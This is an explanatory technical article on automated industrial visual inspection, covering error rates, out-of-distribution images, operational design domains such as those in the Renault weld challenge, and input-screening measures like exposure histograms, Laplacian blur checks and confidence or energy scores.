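# Screening unusual images in automated industrial visual inspection, and the reliability it must reach

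## What an automated inspection station does and how its images can go wrong

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to decide whether each manufactured part is good or defective. Factories use it on welds, connectors, painted panels, medicine vials and engine parts, often in place of human inspectors, whose attention sometimes lapsed. A person who receives a black photograph, or a photograph of the wrong part, sets it aside, but a program that can only answer "good" or "defective" gives one of those answers anyway. A usable system must therefore also recognise images outside the conditions its builders planned for, without treating every harmless difference between parts as a fault.

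### From trigger to ejection

Bosch in India runs an inspection station of this kind in series production, described in *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026). The station checks fuel injector needles, small polished metal parts with a sealing line near the tip. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that times and switches machinery, runs the sequence. A servo motor turns the needle through a full circle in steps of 20 degrees. At each of the 18 stops, one camera photographs the seat, the end that seals, and another photographs the shaft, which makes 36 images per needle. One neural network outlines suspected defects in the seat images and classifies them by type. A second network classifies each shaft image as showing either a needle that rotates true or one that is bent or misaligned.

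The station applies fixed rules to both outputs to reach a verdict. The engineers derived these rules from the existing quality standards for the part. The rules ignore marks of up to 8 by 8 pixels. They also tolerate grinding marks of up to 40 by 30 pixels in the lower two-thirds of the seat, but more than five tolerated marks in one image count as a defect. The station rejects the needle if any seat finding remains in any view after the rules are applied, or if three shaft images are bad.

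Timing matters more when the part moves on a conveyor than when it sits in a fixture, as the needle does. *Deep Learning-Based Intelligent Sorting of Potato Tubers and Mineral Impurities* describes a machine that removes stones and similar impurities from potatoes. A photoelectric sensor detects an object entering the picture area and triggers the camera, which sits in a dark box under an LED lamp to keep out daylight. A computer classifies the image and sends the result to the PLC. The PLC uses the belt speed and the distance to the ejector to calculate when the object will arrive, then fires a pneumatic actuator at that moment. If the timing is off, the actuator removes the wrong object even though the classification was correct.

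Lighting affects which defects appear in an image. *In-Line Defect Detection on Painted Surfaces in Motion Using Template Matching* describes a system that inspects the painted covers of water heaters under dark-field lighting. The camera faces the paint head-on while a lamp shines across it at a low angle, so that irregularities stand out from the flat surface. How well a defect shows depends on its orientation to the lamp, so the system takes two images of each surface, one lit from the left and one from the right. If one lamp failed, some defects would not appear in the images.

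Movement also limits how long the exposure can be. *Integration of Machine Vision and PLC-Based Control for Scalable Quality Inspection* (Maślanka, Jancarczyk and Rysinski, 2025) uses a 15-millisecond exposure for plastic and electrical parts. A water heater cover on the painting line travels at up to 3.2 metres a minute, so it would move up to 0.8 millimetres during that exposure, enough to blur a small crater. A short, strong flash avoids this. It also makes images more consistent, which is the reason *Detecting Machining Defects inside Engine Piston Chamber with Computer Vision* gives for the infrared flash in its station.

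The software must process images as fast as the line produces them. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, worked on a line that makes strips of plastic medicine vials. They had 500 milliseconds between acquisitions, and their software had to process 60 image patches for each strip. Where time allows, repeating the check helps. Maślanka and colleagues programmed the PLC to verify results three times before acting on them, which cut false classifications by 28% compared with the camera alone. Repetition removes momentary glitches, but it doesn't correct a lasting fault such as a broken lamp, which affects all three pictures in the same way.

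### Three ways of reaching a verdict

The oldest inspection software is rule-based, meaning an engineer specifies what to measure and which values are acceptable. In template matching, the method used for the water heater covers, the program slides a small stored pattern across the image and reports where the two match. Anyone can trace how such a program reached its result, which is one reason the Bosch station keeps rules for its last step. However, Ferrari and colleagues point out that hand-set thresholds usually fit only one product and one camera arrangement, and that simple rules often fail to distinguish a moving bubble in a vial from a foreign particle.

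A classifier learns from labelled examples instead. El Houd, El Hachem and Painvin (2021), in *Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry*, studied one at the car-parts maker Faurecia, for four exhaust-system welds that the factory's leak test does not cover. The network learned from images of good and defective welds and returned a score for each class. Defective welds are rare in production, so it had few to learn from. Its accuracy was 97.5% on one weld and 57.5% on another, against a customer's target of 97%. El Houd and colleagues also mapped which pixels most influenced each classification. One defective weld had passed as good because the network relied on the wrong region of the image, an error that an overall accuracy figure does not reveal. Adding a measure from these maps to the class scores raised accuracy above the target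 for all four welds.

An anomaly detector copes with the shortage of defects by learning only or mainly from good parts. It gives each new image an anomaly score, which rises as the image departs from the good ones, and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. Ferrari and colleagues trained a network on 2.8 million image patches from 782 good strips of vials. The network compresses each patch to 64 numbers and rebuilds the patch from them. Because it was trained only on good vials, it rebuilds those well and most other things badly, so the anomaly score is the dissimilarity between the original and the copy. Other detectors store features from good images and measure how far a new image is from the nearest stored entry. Ferrari and colleagues still needed some defective vials to set their thresholds.

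### Counting the errors

Krishnaraj and Chopade tested the Bosch station on 380 needles that were not used in training. The factory had already labelled each needle good or defective using its established quality procedure.

| | Station rejects | Station passes |
|---|---|---|
| Defective needles (104) | 104 | 0 (false accepts) |
| Good needles (276) | 30 (false rejects) | 246 |

A false accept, or escape, is a defective part that the system passes as good. A false reject is a good part that the system rejects. Sensitivity, often called recall, is the share of defective parts that the system rejects. The station rejected all 104 defective needles, a sensitivity of 100%. Specificity is the share of good parts that the system passes. The station passed 246 of 276 good needles, a specificity of 89.1% and a false reject rate of 10.9%. Using only the two networks, without the rules, it would have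 rejected 159 good needles, or 57.6%.

Zero escapes in 104 is encouraging, but a station that missed 2% of defects would still get through 104 of them without an error about one time in eight. (How many parts a proof requires is a matter for the acceptance test, the agreed test that a system must pass before production.)

Precision is the share of rejected parts that really are defective, here 104 of 134, or 77.6%. It depends on how common defects are. More than a quarter of the test needles were defective. If only 1% were defective, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the station would reject all 100 defective needles in a batch of 10,000 along with about 1,076 good ones, and precision would fall to 8.5%.

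The detection rate also depends on whether one counts individual defects or defective parts. On single images, the Bosch seat network found only 37% of the defects that people had marked. The station still caught every defective needle, because it needs to find only one rejectable defect in one of many views, and a defect hidden by a reflection at one angle may be visible at the next.

All these figures are calculated at a single threshold, whereas AUROC, the measure that most research on anomaly detectors reports, does not depend on one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose two defective parts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good parts score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The defective part scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking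 no better than chance. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists for that set of images, but not that the factory has chosen it or that it will still be good next month.

### Four kinds of unusual image

Researchers call an image out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the model's training data, whether or not the part in it is defective. This label is too broad for a factory to act on, because the images it covers require quite different responses.

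Some unusual images show acceptable variation, which the station should pass. For example, handling a vial makes bubbles in the liquid and leaves droplets in the neck, in different places each time, but the vial is fine. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports false alarms on acceptable variation in an inspection cell on a working assembly line for cooker hoods. Its defect detection was about 85% accurate, and most of the errors were false alarms on the white version of the hood, which the factory sells as a normal product.

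A known defect is a fault that the engineers have already named and judged unacceptable, such as a damaged needle tip or a bent connector pin. The station should reject the part, and because the fault has a name, someone can look for its cause. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes a camera at a GE Appliances plant in Georgia that checks the gaskets on ovens. When it spots the wrong one, it stops that part of the line and sets off loud music to summon staff. The company estimates that a halted assembly line costs $300 to $500 a minute, so a false alarm there is expensive too.

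An unknown defect is harder to handle because nobody has yet decided whether it matters. One of Ferrari and colleagues' vials had a burn on its body. The network, trained on good vials, could not represent the burn and produced a bubble in its place. The anomaly score measures this kind of mismatch, so a detector can respond to a fault that no one has labelled, but the score does not show whether the fault is serious. Rejecting the part is the safe response where parts are cheap. Where they are costly or critical, there is a case for a third verdict of "unknown", which refers the part or its image to a person. *Deep-learning-based out-of-distribution data detection in visual inspection images* (2023) argues for this in industries such as aerospace, on the ground that many inspection models are overconfident about new or rare defects. Ordinary lines need people too. *Learning-augmented robotic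 automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes an automated cell for soldering motors whose checks caught 78% of soldering failures, and it recommends periodic human inspection for these failures and for unforeseen anomalies.

Some images can't be judged by anyone. The flash fails and the frame is black, the lens has slipped and everything is blurred, or the object under the camera is the wrong part. Such an image holds little or no evidence about the part that should have been in it, so passing that part would ship it uninspected, and rejecting it would probably scrap a good one. A failed flash will also spoil the image of every later part until it is fixed. The right response is to refer the affected parts and repair the station. The motor cell checks for wrong parts separately, using a model that accepts pictures together with written instructions. The model compares the scene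 with a reference photograph and flags a stray screw, a packaging bag or a motor lying upside down. Checking the image in this way, separately from judging the part, is called input screening.

The image alone does not always show which of these cases applies. A part in a new material may be an acceptable variation or the wrong part, and only the written operating conditions can determine which.

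### Why confidence and anomaly scores do not separate the cases

A classifier's confidence does not necessarily fall when an image is strange. A typical classifier computes one raw score per class, raises the number e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their sum. The outputs add up to 100% whatever the image shows, and there is no output for "neither". They depend only on the difference between the raw scores. If a black frame yields 4 for "good" and 0 for "defective", the output is e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98% good. Training shapes the raw scores for images like the training images, but the scores for a black frame are largely accidental.

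Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, measured how camera faults affect the confidence of a network's predictions. They took five networks trained on a large collection of everyday photographs and simulated faults on 100,000 test images at a time. Blur almost always lowered the confidence of MobileNet25, a small network. ResNet50's confidence fell at first as blur increased, but was often high again on very heavily blurred images. Cutting the brightness to a fifth had almost no effect on NASNetAlarge: an undarkened image had higher confidence than a darkened one only 52% of the time. When every pixel was replaced with random black or white, NASNetAlarge still gave very high confidence and assigned all of the images to the class "window screen". These were not factory images, and the networks are old. But the five behaved so differently that Sun and Lampert thought it hard to predict how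 any given network will react to a given fault, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use confidence as an alarm.

Anomaly detectors have a different weakness. They tend to react to strange images, but the score does not show what was strange. *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) examines a detector of the library kind. A pretrained network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch by 384 numbers. The detector scores a new patch *z* by its distance ‖*z* − *m*‖ from the most similar patch *m* in the good images. The image's score is the average of its five highest patch scores. The difference between *z* and *m* also has a direction, which might carry some information about the cause. The score keeps only the distance, so a scratch and a dimmed lamp that shift a patch equally far produce the same score.

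On pictures of bottles, this detector ranked every defective image above every good one, an AUROC of 1. Muhamath set the threshold so that 5% of good bottles would exceed it, then added random noise to the good images, as a poor sensor might. All of them exceeded the threshold. When good and defective images both carried noise, the AUROC was still about 0.73, so the detector kept some of its ability to rank defective images above good ones, even though its threshold had become useless.

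Changes in lighting and camera distance do similar damage. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, used a public set of product images in which the anomalies are missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They randomly made some test images darker or smaller in the frame and left others unchanged. The AUROC of one of the strongest detectors fell from 97.7% to 68.1%, and that of another fell from 96.4% to 62.3%. Neither change adds or removes a part, yet many good images now scored as more anomalous than the median real anomaly had under normal conditions. Efe and Temizel altered the images by computer and make no claim about real changes on a factory floor, so the drop there may be a different size, but the confusion of good images with anomalies follows from how the score works.

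How much of the image is disturbed gives a clue to the cause. *Renormaly* (2026) observes that a change of lighting disturbs nearly every patch, while a local defect disturbs only the patches it covers. Averaging the five worst patches discards that information. A detector that kept it would still sometimes be wrong because, as Muhamath points out, glare can be confined to one spot and a large defect can spread across the whole part.

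## Defining the conditions the camera is expected to meet

Engineers call the written operating conditions of an automated system its operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from automated driving, where it covers the roads, weather and times of day for which a manufacturer designed the driving function. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes it as the boundary within which the system has to work properly. *Defining operational design domain for autonomous systems* (Adedjouma, Botella and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition for any industry and tries it on a maritime case. The draft Annex 22 to the European rules for making medicines has a related concept, the "input sample space". For an inspection station, the ODD is the set of image and production conditions under which the station should give a correct verdict, so a cracked weld in a good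 photograph is inside the ODD, while a perfect weld photographed in the dark is outside it.

### Writing the conditions down

Much of the detailed guidance comes from aviation. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues describe an ODD as a list of parameters, each with a range of admissible values and, where it matters, a record of how often each value occurs. Some parameters, such as brightness and blur, describe the surroundings. Others describe the operation, which at a camera station would include the position of the part, and a third group describes the health of the equipment. For the painted-cover system with a lamp on each side, the equipment parameters would need to state whether the system may go on judging covers when one lamp has failed.

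Some factors take a number and others a list of names. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) builds the specification from statements that each include or exclude a condition. Explicit exclusions are worth the trouble, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the engineers ruled out an oily surface or forgot about it. For a weld station the entries might look like this (the values are invented):

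| Factor | Entry | Response outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Average grey level of the weld area from 80 to 170, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Refer the part; check the lamp |
| Blur | Camera resolves lines 0.2 mm wide on a test target | Refer the part; check focus and vibration |
| Rotation | Up to 10° either way from the reference position | Refer the part; check the fixture |
| Position | Up to 5 mm from the reference position, in any direction | Refer the part; check the fixture |
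| Part variant | Models A and B | Refer the part; check the production order |
| Surface | Bare steel; oil film excluded | Refer the part; check the cleaning step |

Each entry names a unit and a way of measuring, without which two people could read the same number differently.

Separate ranges also do not settle whether the station must handle several extremes at once. Four numerical factors with two extremes each have 16 combinations in which every factor is at its limit, such as the darkest, blurriest image of a part turned and shifted as far as possible. The station may handle each extreme alone but fail on the combination. Kaakai and colleagues call such points corner cases and separate those the system must handle from those outside its intended function. A complete ODD therefore contains rules linking the factors, such as a tighter blur limit for dark images, as well as ranges.

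Machine vision customers and suppliers can set down these conditions using VDI's *Machine vision* (2024), a German standard that guides them through a requirement specification and a system specification. Metrology News' *Image Processing VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 Part 2 Standard Clarified and Expanded* (2024) reports that the revised standard gives more attention to the factors that influence an image and calls for both sides to agree on the acceptance test conditions in advance.

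### The Renault weld challenge

Renault and Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI, published an ODD for a real inspection task as part of a 2025 competition, Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*. The task is to judge welds on car bodies from photographs taken on the production line. An operator currently inspects every weld for legal reasons connected with safety, and Renault wants software that reduces this work. The software must return OK, KO (defective) or UNKNOWN. Confiance AI's *How to build your AI component* specifies that it receives the name of the weld seam and the image resolution along with the photograph.

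An operator reviews every image marked KO or UNKNOWN, according to the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection*, a later page on the same task. The system therefore saves work only when it marks an image OK, and a defective weld can pass without human review only if that verdict is wrong. An image outside the operational design domain (ODD) should always produce UNKNOWN.

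The competition's home page gives a total of 22,851 images, of which 500 (2.2%) show defective welds. Confiance AI's *Dataset Description* has 22,753 images from three seams. The later page describes a fuller set of about 114,000 images from 12 types of seam, with 1.4% defective. The small discrepancy in the count probably does no harm, but the discrepancies in the operating conditions are more serious. They appear when one compares the home page with Confiance AI's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, which explains how the organisers tested the entries, and Confiance AI's *FAQ*, which collects their answers to participants.

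| Factor | Confiance AI, home page | Confiance AI, evaluation protocol | Confiance AI, FAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60 to 140 "lumens" | Until the image is too dark or too bright to see the weld | Until a person can no longer see the weld |
| Blur | "Variable" | Until the weld is not visible | Until a person can no longer see the state of the weld |
| Rotation | −10° to 10° | −30° to 30° | No limit given |
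| Position | 5 mm, about 100 pixels | 0 to 20 pixels along both axes, at either resolution | No limit given |

The brightness range is 60 to 140 lumens, but lumens measure the light a lamp gives out, which cannot be read off a photograph. The dataset page records brightness as a percentage. The range would make sense as a percentage of normal brightness, but none of the pages defines it that way. For blur, "variable" sets no limit, so no image could fall outside it.

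The position limits differ by more than they seem to. If 5 millimetres correspond to 100 pixels, then 20 pixels correspond to 1 millimetre. The test shifts the image by the same amount along both axes, so the largest shift is about 1.4 millimetres along one diagonal. The test leaves out every other direction, including the opposite one along the same diagonal. Some of the images have half the resolution, so a 20-pixel shift in them would be twice as large.

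Later documents don't settle which rotation limit is right either. The foundation's page keeps ±10°. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom, cites the weld task as a simple example of an ODD. It combines the rotation limit from one page, ±30°, with the position limit from the other, 5 millimetres.

### What the mismatch does to an acceptance test

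The home page requires a system to return UNKNOWN for any weld turned by more than 10°, but the evaluation protocol measures correct verdicts up to 30° either way. If the test angles are evenly spaced, about two thirds of them are beyond 10°. A system that followed the specification would therefore probably lose marks. A rival system that guessed at every angle could score higher, and the customer would then have rewarded behaviour it had asked suppliers to avoid.

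The error in position is in the opposite direction and is more dangerous, because the test covers too little of the stated range. A system could get full marks for shifts of about a millimetre and still fail at four millimetres, which is well within the range given on the home page. The test result would not reveal this, so the factory would discover it in production.

In the competition, rotation and position each counted for about 5% of the final score, so neither error is likely to have changed the ranking much. But an acceptance test usually ends in a pass or a fail, and either error could decide which. It could also cause a dispute that nobody can resolve. If the inspection misses a defective weld at 15°, the supplier and the customer can cite different pages. To prevent this, a single document with a version number should state the limits, and the program that generates the test images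 should take its values from that document.

### Test images from outside the conditions

The organisers also tested whether a system detects when an image is unfit to judge, and scored this part by AUROC. They built two sets of images, each with a balanced mix of normal and out-of-domain cases. For the real set, people picked out available photographs with excessive blur, extreme lighting or an obstruction hiding the weld. For the synthetic set, the organisers heavily damaged images with blur, abnormal brightness, strong colour errors, or random noise combined with dead pixels. The criterion for both sets was "Is the weld sufficiently visible?"

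A weld turned by 45° is fully visible, so it is inside the ODD by this criterion, although it is outside the ODD given on the home page. Neither list of faults includes excessive rotation or displacement, so a system that doesn't check the part's position could get a perfect score for detecting out-of-domain images.

The organisers chose these images to be unambiguous to people. This makes the labels reliable, since people agree on how to classify a black frame, but it excludes the borderline images that cause the most trouble on a production line, such as those taken as a lamp dims over months. One participant sent in two borderline images and asked how to classify them. In the first, an obstacle was in the picture but the weld was still visible, and the organisers ruled it inside the domain. The second was dark, and they called it ambiguous but thought it was probably just outside.

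### Numerical limits and visibility rules

With a numerical limit, everyone who measures in the same way gets the same answer. A program can apply the limit to every image, and a test engineer can produce images at 9° and 11° to check whether the system changes its behaviour where it should. But the size of a change to an image is a poor guide to how much harder the image becomes to inspect. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that the same brightness adjustment makes objects harder to see in a bright image and easier to see in a dark one. An image's average brightness can also be well within range while glare covers the only part of the seam that matters.

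A visibility rule sets the limit by whether the image contains the evidence. It also covers faults that nobody thought to list, such as the obstacle in the participant's photograph. But it sacrifices repeatability, because two inspectors may disagree, and one inspector may judge the same image differently on another screen or with less time. A program can apply the rule only through a measurable substitute for the inspector's judgement. The organisers supplied a blur measurement with each image and labelled images below 950 as blurred, but they told participants that this value was unrelated to the ODD.

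A visibility rule needs to be worded as carefully as a numerical limit is set. The FAQ sets the limit for blur at the point where a person can no longer see the *state* of the weld, but it sets the limit for brightness at the point where a person can no longer see the weld. As an image darkens, a fine crack disappears long before the seam does, so a fairly dark image could satisfy the brightness rule while hiding the defect the station is meant to find.

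Experiments can turn a visibility rule into numerical limits. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, damaged photographs by varying amounts and measured each change on a scale from 0, no visible loss, to 1, complete loss of visual information. They showed the images to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car in the picture. They set the limit for each kind of damage at the point where people became significantly less accurate than on the undamaged photographs. The limit was 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for random colour changes. Within that limit, Hu and colleagues require a model to be at least as accurate as it is on the undamaged photographs.

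Checking the requirement means estimating the loss of accuracy and adding a margin for sampling error. For the network ResNet50 and random noise, the average loss was 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The upper 95% bound is 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145, or about 1.5 percentage points. The network failed because the bound must be zero or less. The test is severe, since even a model with no true loss would fail it about 19 times in 20, because the margin for sampling error would usually put the bound above zero. A factory using this method would first have to agree on a small tolerated loss.

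It would also have to repeat the experiment with its own images and inspectors. The limit for image compression was 0.94 on one collection of photographs and 0.60 on another with much lower resolution, and spotting a car is far easier than spotting a pore in a weld. The scale compares a damaged image with its undamaged original. Engineers have that original when they make test images, so they can use the method to set limits on blur and light before an acceptance test. They cannot use it to check images on the line, where no undamaged original exists. The scale also does not apply to geometric changes such as rotation, which would still need limits in degrees and millimetres.

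Even a perfect visibility rule would describe only what people can see, and the software may still misjudge an image that an inspector can read. In a later experiment with 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of image damage, Shen and colleagues found no model that fully matched people across the range from slight damage to complete loss. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the images were everyday photographs, so the size of the gap on a factory line today is unknown.

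### Written conditions, training data and correct verdicts

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the ODD from the situations in which the model works. It draws the ODD as a region within the space of all possible situations. Inside the ODD is a smaller region that the model covers, with holes where the model makes errors. The paper's example is a car that reads traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training images may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that is well represented in the data because of how the engineers tuned the training.

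At a camera station, the written conditions can go beyond the training data without anyone intending it. Suppose the ODD allows a shift of 5 millimetres, but the fixture was new when the engineers collected their images and held every part to within 1 millimetre. The training data then contain no examples of shifts between 1 and 5 millimetres. Kaakai and colleagues discuss a similar case in aviation, where a take-off system has to work at airfields below sea level but there are too few records from such places to train on. They restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above, while the larger system around it remains responsible for lower altitudes. A factory can likewise refer parts shifted by more than 1 millimetre until it has images of such shifts.

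Training data can also extend beyond the written conditions. Images from the first weeks of a line may include welds held at 20° by a fixture since replaced, or a surface finish no longer in production. If the ODD excludes such images, the station should refer them to an operator, even if the model may judge them correctly. These referrals take up the operator's time, so if they happen often, the engineers can test the wider range and extend the ODD. This is safer than accepting the model's judgments outside the ODD because they appear correct.

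The mismatch most likely to cause an escape is an error inside both regions, such as the network's failure to catch a defective exhaust weld in the study by El Houd and colleagues. A check on the operating conditions would correctly accept a clear image of such a weld, so these errors can be found only by testing the network's verdicts.

A written ODD can also omit a relevant factor. If a technician fits a lamp of a different colour, brightness, blur, rotation and position may all remain in range even though the images look quite unlike the training data. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that lies inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the ODD included one more parameter. Confusing units can have a similar effect. In their example, an altitude of 20,000 feet enters the system as 2,000 and looks normal. A camera station could have the same problem with the weld data,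 because 100 pixels represents twice the distance at half resolution that it does at full resolution.

Making the data match the written conditions takes planning before anyone collects images. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) recommends turning the operational design domain (ODD) into a dataset specification that lists which attributes must vary across the images. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes two properties to check afterwards. The data are complete if they span the combinations of conditions in the ODD, and representative if those combinations occur in the proportions the ODD prescribes.

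Covering every combination of conditions takes many images. Dividing brightness, blur, rotation and position into five bands each gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 1,875 for three seams. The weld challenge had 500 defective images, too few to put even one in each combination, and most of its 22,351 good images presumably cluster around normal conditions. This is one reason to degrade images artificially, as the organisers did, although this fills the empty combinations only with the kinds of blur and darkness that a program can imitate.

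### Deriving the conditions from data

Engineers find it hard to foresee every factor and combination, so they can try to infer the expected conditions from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this at the German Aerospace Center, described in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the measured conditions, which at a camera station might be brightness, blur, rotation and position.

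Christensen and colleagues place a small hill, called a kernel, on every point and use these hills to define the ODD. The simplest approach would be to draw the tightest convex boundary around all the points, like a rubber band around nails in a board, but this would also enclose any empty space between them. If a line produces bright, blurred images and dark, sharp ones, the boundary would include some intermediate combinations that nobody has recorded.

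The procedure starts with setting some acceptable records aside for later. Among the rest, it merges records that the sensors could not tell apart, so that a condition does not gain weight merely by recurring. Each remaining record *i* then gets a kernel, which for a new condition *x* has the value

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ).

Here *k* indexes the measured factors, and *vᵢₖ* sets the kernel's width in each. The kernel's value is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. Kernels are widest where records lie close together, wide enough to bridge the usual gaps between neighbours. An isolated record gets a narrow kernel, so a single odd measurement adds little to the ODD.

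The next step combines the kernels into one score, called the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two nearby records contribute 0.5 and 0.4 and the others nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If engineers have records they know to be unacceptable, the procedure shrinks the most influential kernels until the affinity at each of those records is below a chosen maximum. Finally, it uses the records set aside at the start to choose a cut-off. With a budget of 10%, about one acceptable record in ten will fall below the cut-off and count as outside.

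All this assumes that the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are right and that future conditions will resemble the records used to set the cut-off. The kernels also treat the factors as independent of one another within a small neighbourhood. Christensen and colleagues did not test what happens when labels are wrong or conditions shift after data collection, though both are common in factories.

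The method was tested on a system that warns pilots of collisions, for which the true operational design domain (ODD) was already known. In one experiment, a block of conditions was removed to check whether the derived ODD would wrongly include it. The convex boundary included 54.7% of test points from the block, and the kernel method included 4.2%. When the points in the block were supplied as records known to be unacceptable, that figure fell to 0.55%.

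The kernel method was much worse at recognising all the conditions inside the operational design domain (ODD). For the part of the system that handles vertical manoeuvres, it used 622,110 records. More than 99% of the test conditions it accepted were inside the ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the test conditions that were inside. For horizontal manoeuvres it accepted 46%. These shares were low because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the permitted range.

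The main objection to deriving an ODD from data, which Christensen and colleagues state, is that the result shows where records are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. If a lamp was already failing while a factory collected its images, dim images become part of the ODD unless someone labels them unacceptable. If the factory collected its images in winter, summer sunlight through a roof window falls outside the ODD, even if the model could handle it. Records known to be unacceptable help only near the points they cover. A factor that nobody measured, such as the colour of the lamp, does not appear in the result.

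Adding factors makes the records sparser and the method more sensitive to its settings. In an artificial test with five factors and a fixed cut-off, the derived and true regions shared at most 2.9% of the area they covered together when the kernel width was standard. A narrower width raised this to as much as 59.1%. A camera station could easily have five or six factors, but unlike the test, it would have no known operational design domain (ODD) to guide the choice of width.

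Christensen and colleagues present the method as a way to support expert judgement, not replace it. At a camera station, it may be most useful for checking a document that engineers have already written. If the document allows ±10° and the derived region ends at ±3°, the engineers know which images to collect before the acceptance test. If the derived region includes brightness levels that the document forbids, someone should find out whether the limit is too strict or the lamp was faulty.

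## Checking whether an image is fit to be judged

Input screening software enforces written limits on properties such as brightness and rotation by checking each image. Engineers can measure properties chosen in advance or use a trained model to calculate how much an image differs from the model's training images. Measurements are easy to explain but catch only the faults engineers anticipated. Learned scores can respond to unanticipated faults, but on industrial images they are much less reliable than their AUROCs suggest.

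### Measuring the image directly

An exposure histogram counts the pixels at each grey level, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A program can use it to calculate the average level and the share of pixels at either extreme, where the sensor has recorded no detail. After a failed flash, almost every pixel lies near 0. The histogram does not record where the pixels are, so shuffling them would leave it unchanged.

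Measuring sharpness requires comparing neighbouring pixels. The Laplacian of a pixel is the sum of its four neighbours' values minus four times its own. It is zero where brightness is constant or changes steadily, and large at an abrupt edge. Blur makes edges more gradual, so the variance of the Laplacian across the image falls.

For a single row of pixels, the formula reduces to the left neighbour plus the right neighbour minus twice the centre. A sharp edge with values 50, 50, 50, 150, 150, 150 gives 0, 100, −100, 0 at the four inner pixels, which has a variance of 5,000. A blurred edge with values 50, 60, 85, 115, 140, 150 gives 15, 5, −5, −15, which has a variance of 125.

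Lighting and sensor noise also affect the variance. Halving the light halves every difference and divides the variance by four, so a dim image in perfect focus can fail. On a long row, random sensor noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels adds about 600 to the variance, enough to make the blurred edge look much sharper. Engineers should therefore check exposure first and set a separate sharpness limit for each part variant.

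A program can check a part's position by finding a fixed feature, such as a drilled hole, and comparing its coordinates with the stored ones. If the hole should be at (400, 305) and the program finds it at (412, 300), the part has moved by √(12² + 5²) = 13 pixels. Locating a second feature gives the rotation.

| Measurement | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure histogram | Failed flash, fading lamp, overexposure | Blur, a shifted part, a small patch of glare over the weld |
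| Variance of the Laplacian | Lost focus, motion blur, a fogged lens | A wrong or shifted part, blur masked by noise |
| Offset from reference position | Worn fixture, late trigger, missing part | A wrong part with the same hole, an object covering the weld but not the hole |

All three measurements depend on the part as well as the station. A darker image may come from a fading lamp or a darker batch of steel. A reference target separates the two causes, because if the target looks darker, the station has changed. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared images of a white-balance target on a sorting machine with saved ones to detect changes in the lighting or camera. A target photographed once a shift won't reveal a flash that misfires once an hour, though, so it supplements the check on each image.

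Simple measurements can work well on some faults and fail completely on others, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Their screen checked images of runways seen from approaching aircraft. It measured brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejected any image with a value that was extreme compared with the training images. It rejected every image with medium defocus blur, but only 19% of those with medium "frosted" blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass. It rejected the same share of ordinary test images, although the network that located the runway was wrong on 39% of the frosted ones.

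### Scores from a trained classifier

A classifier already computes several quantities that can serve as a learned OOD score. In the formulas below, a higher score means a less familiar image.

The simplest uses the maximum class probability. If the classifier gives class *c* the raw score *z_c*, the OOD score is

1 − max_c (e^(z_c) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)).

The black frame described earlier has raw scores of 4 for "good" and 0 for "defective". Its OOD score is 0.018, the same as that of an ordinary photograph with raw scores of 8 and 4.

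The energy score keeps the overall size of the raw scores:

E = −log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

The ordinary photograph now scores −8.02 and the black frame −4.02, so a threshold of −6 would separate them. This works only if strange images produce small raw scores, and ordinary training does not guarantee that.

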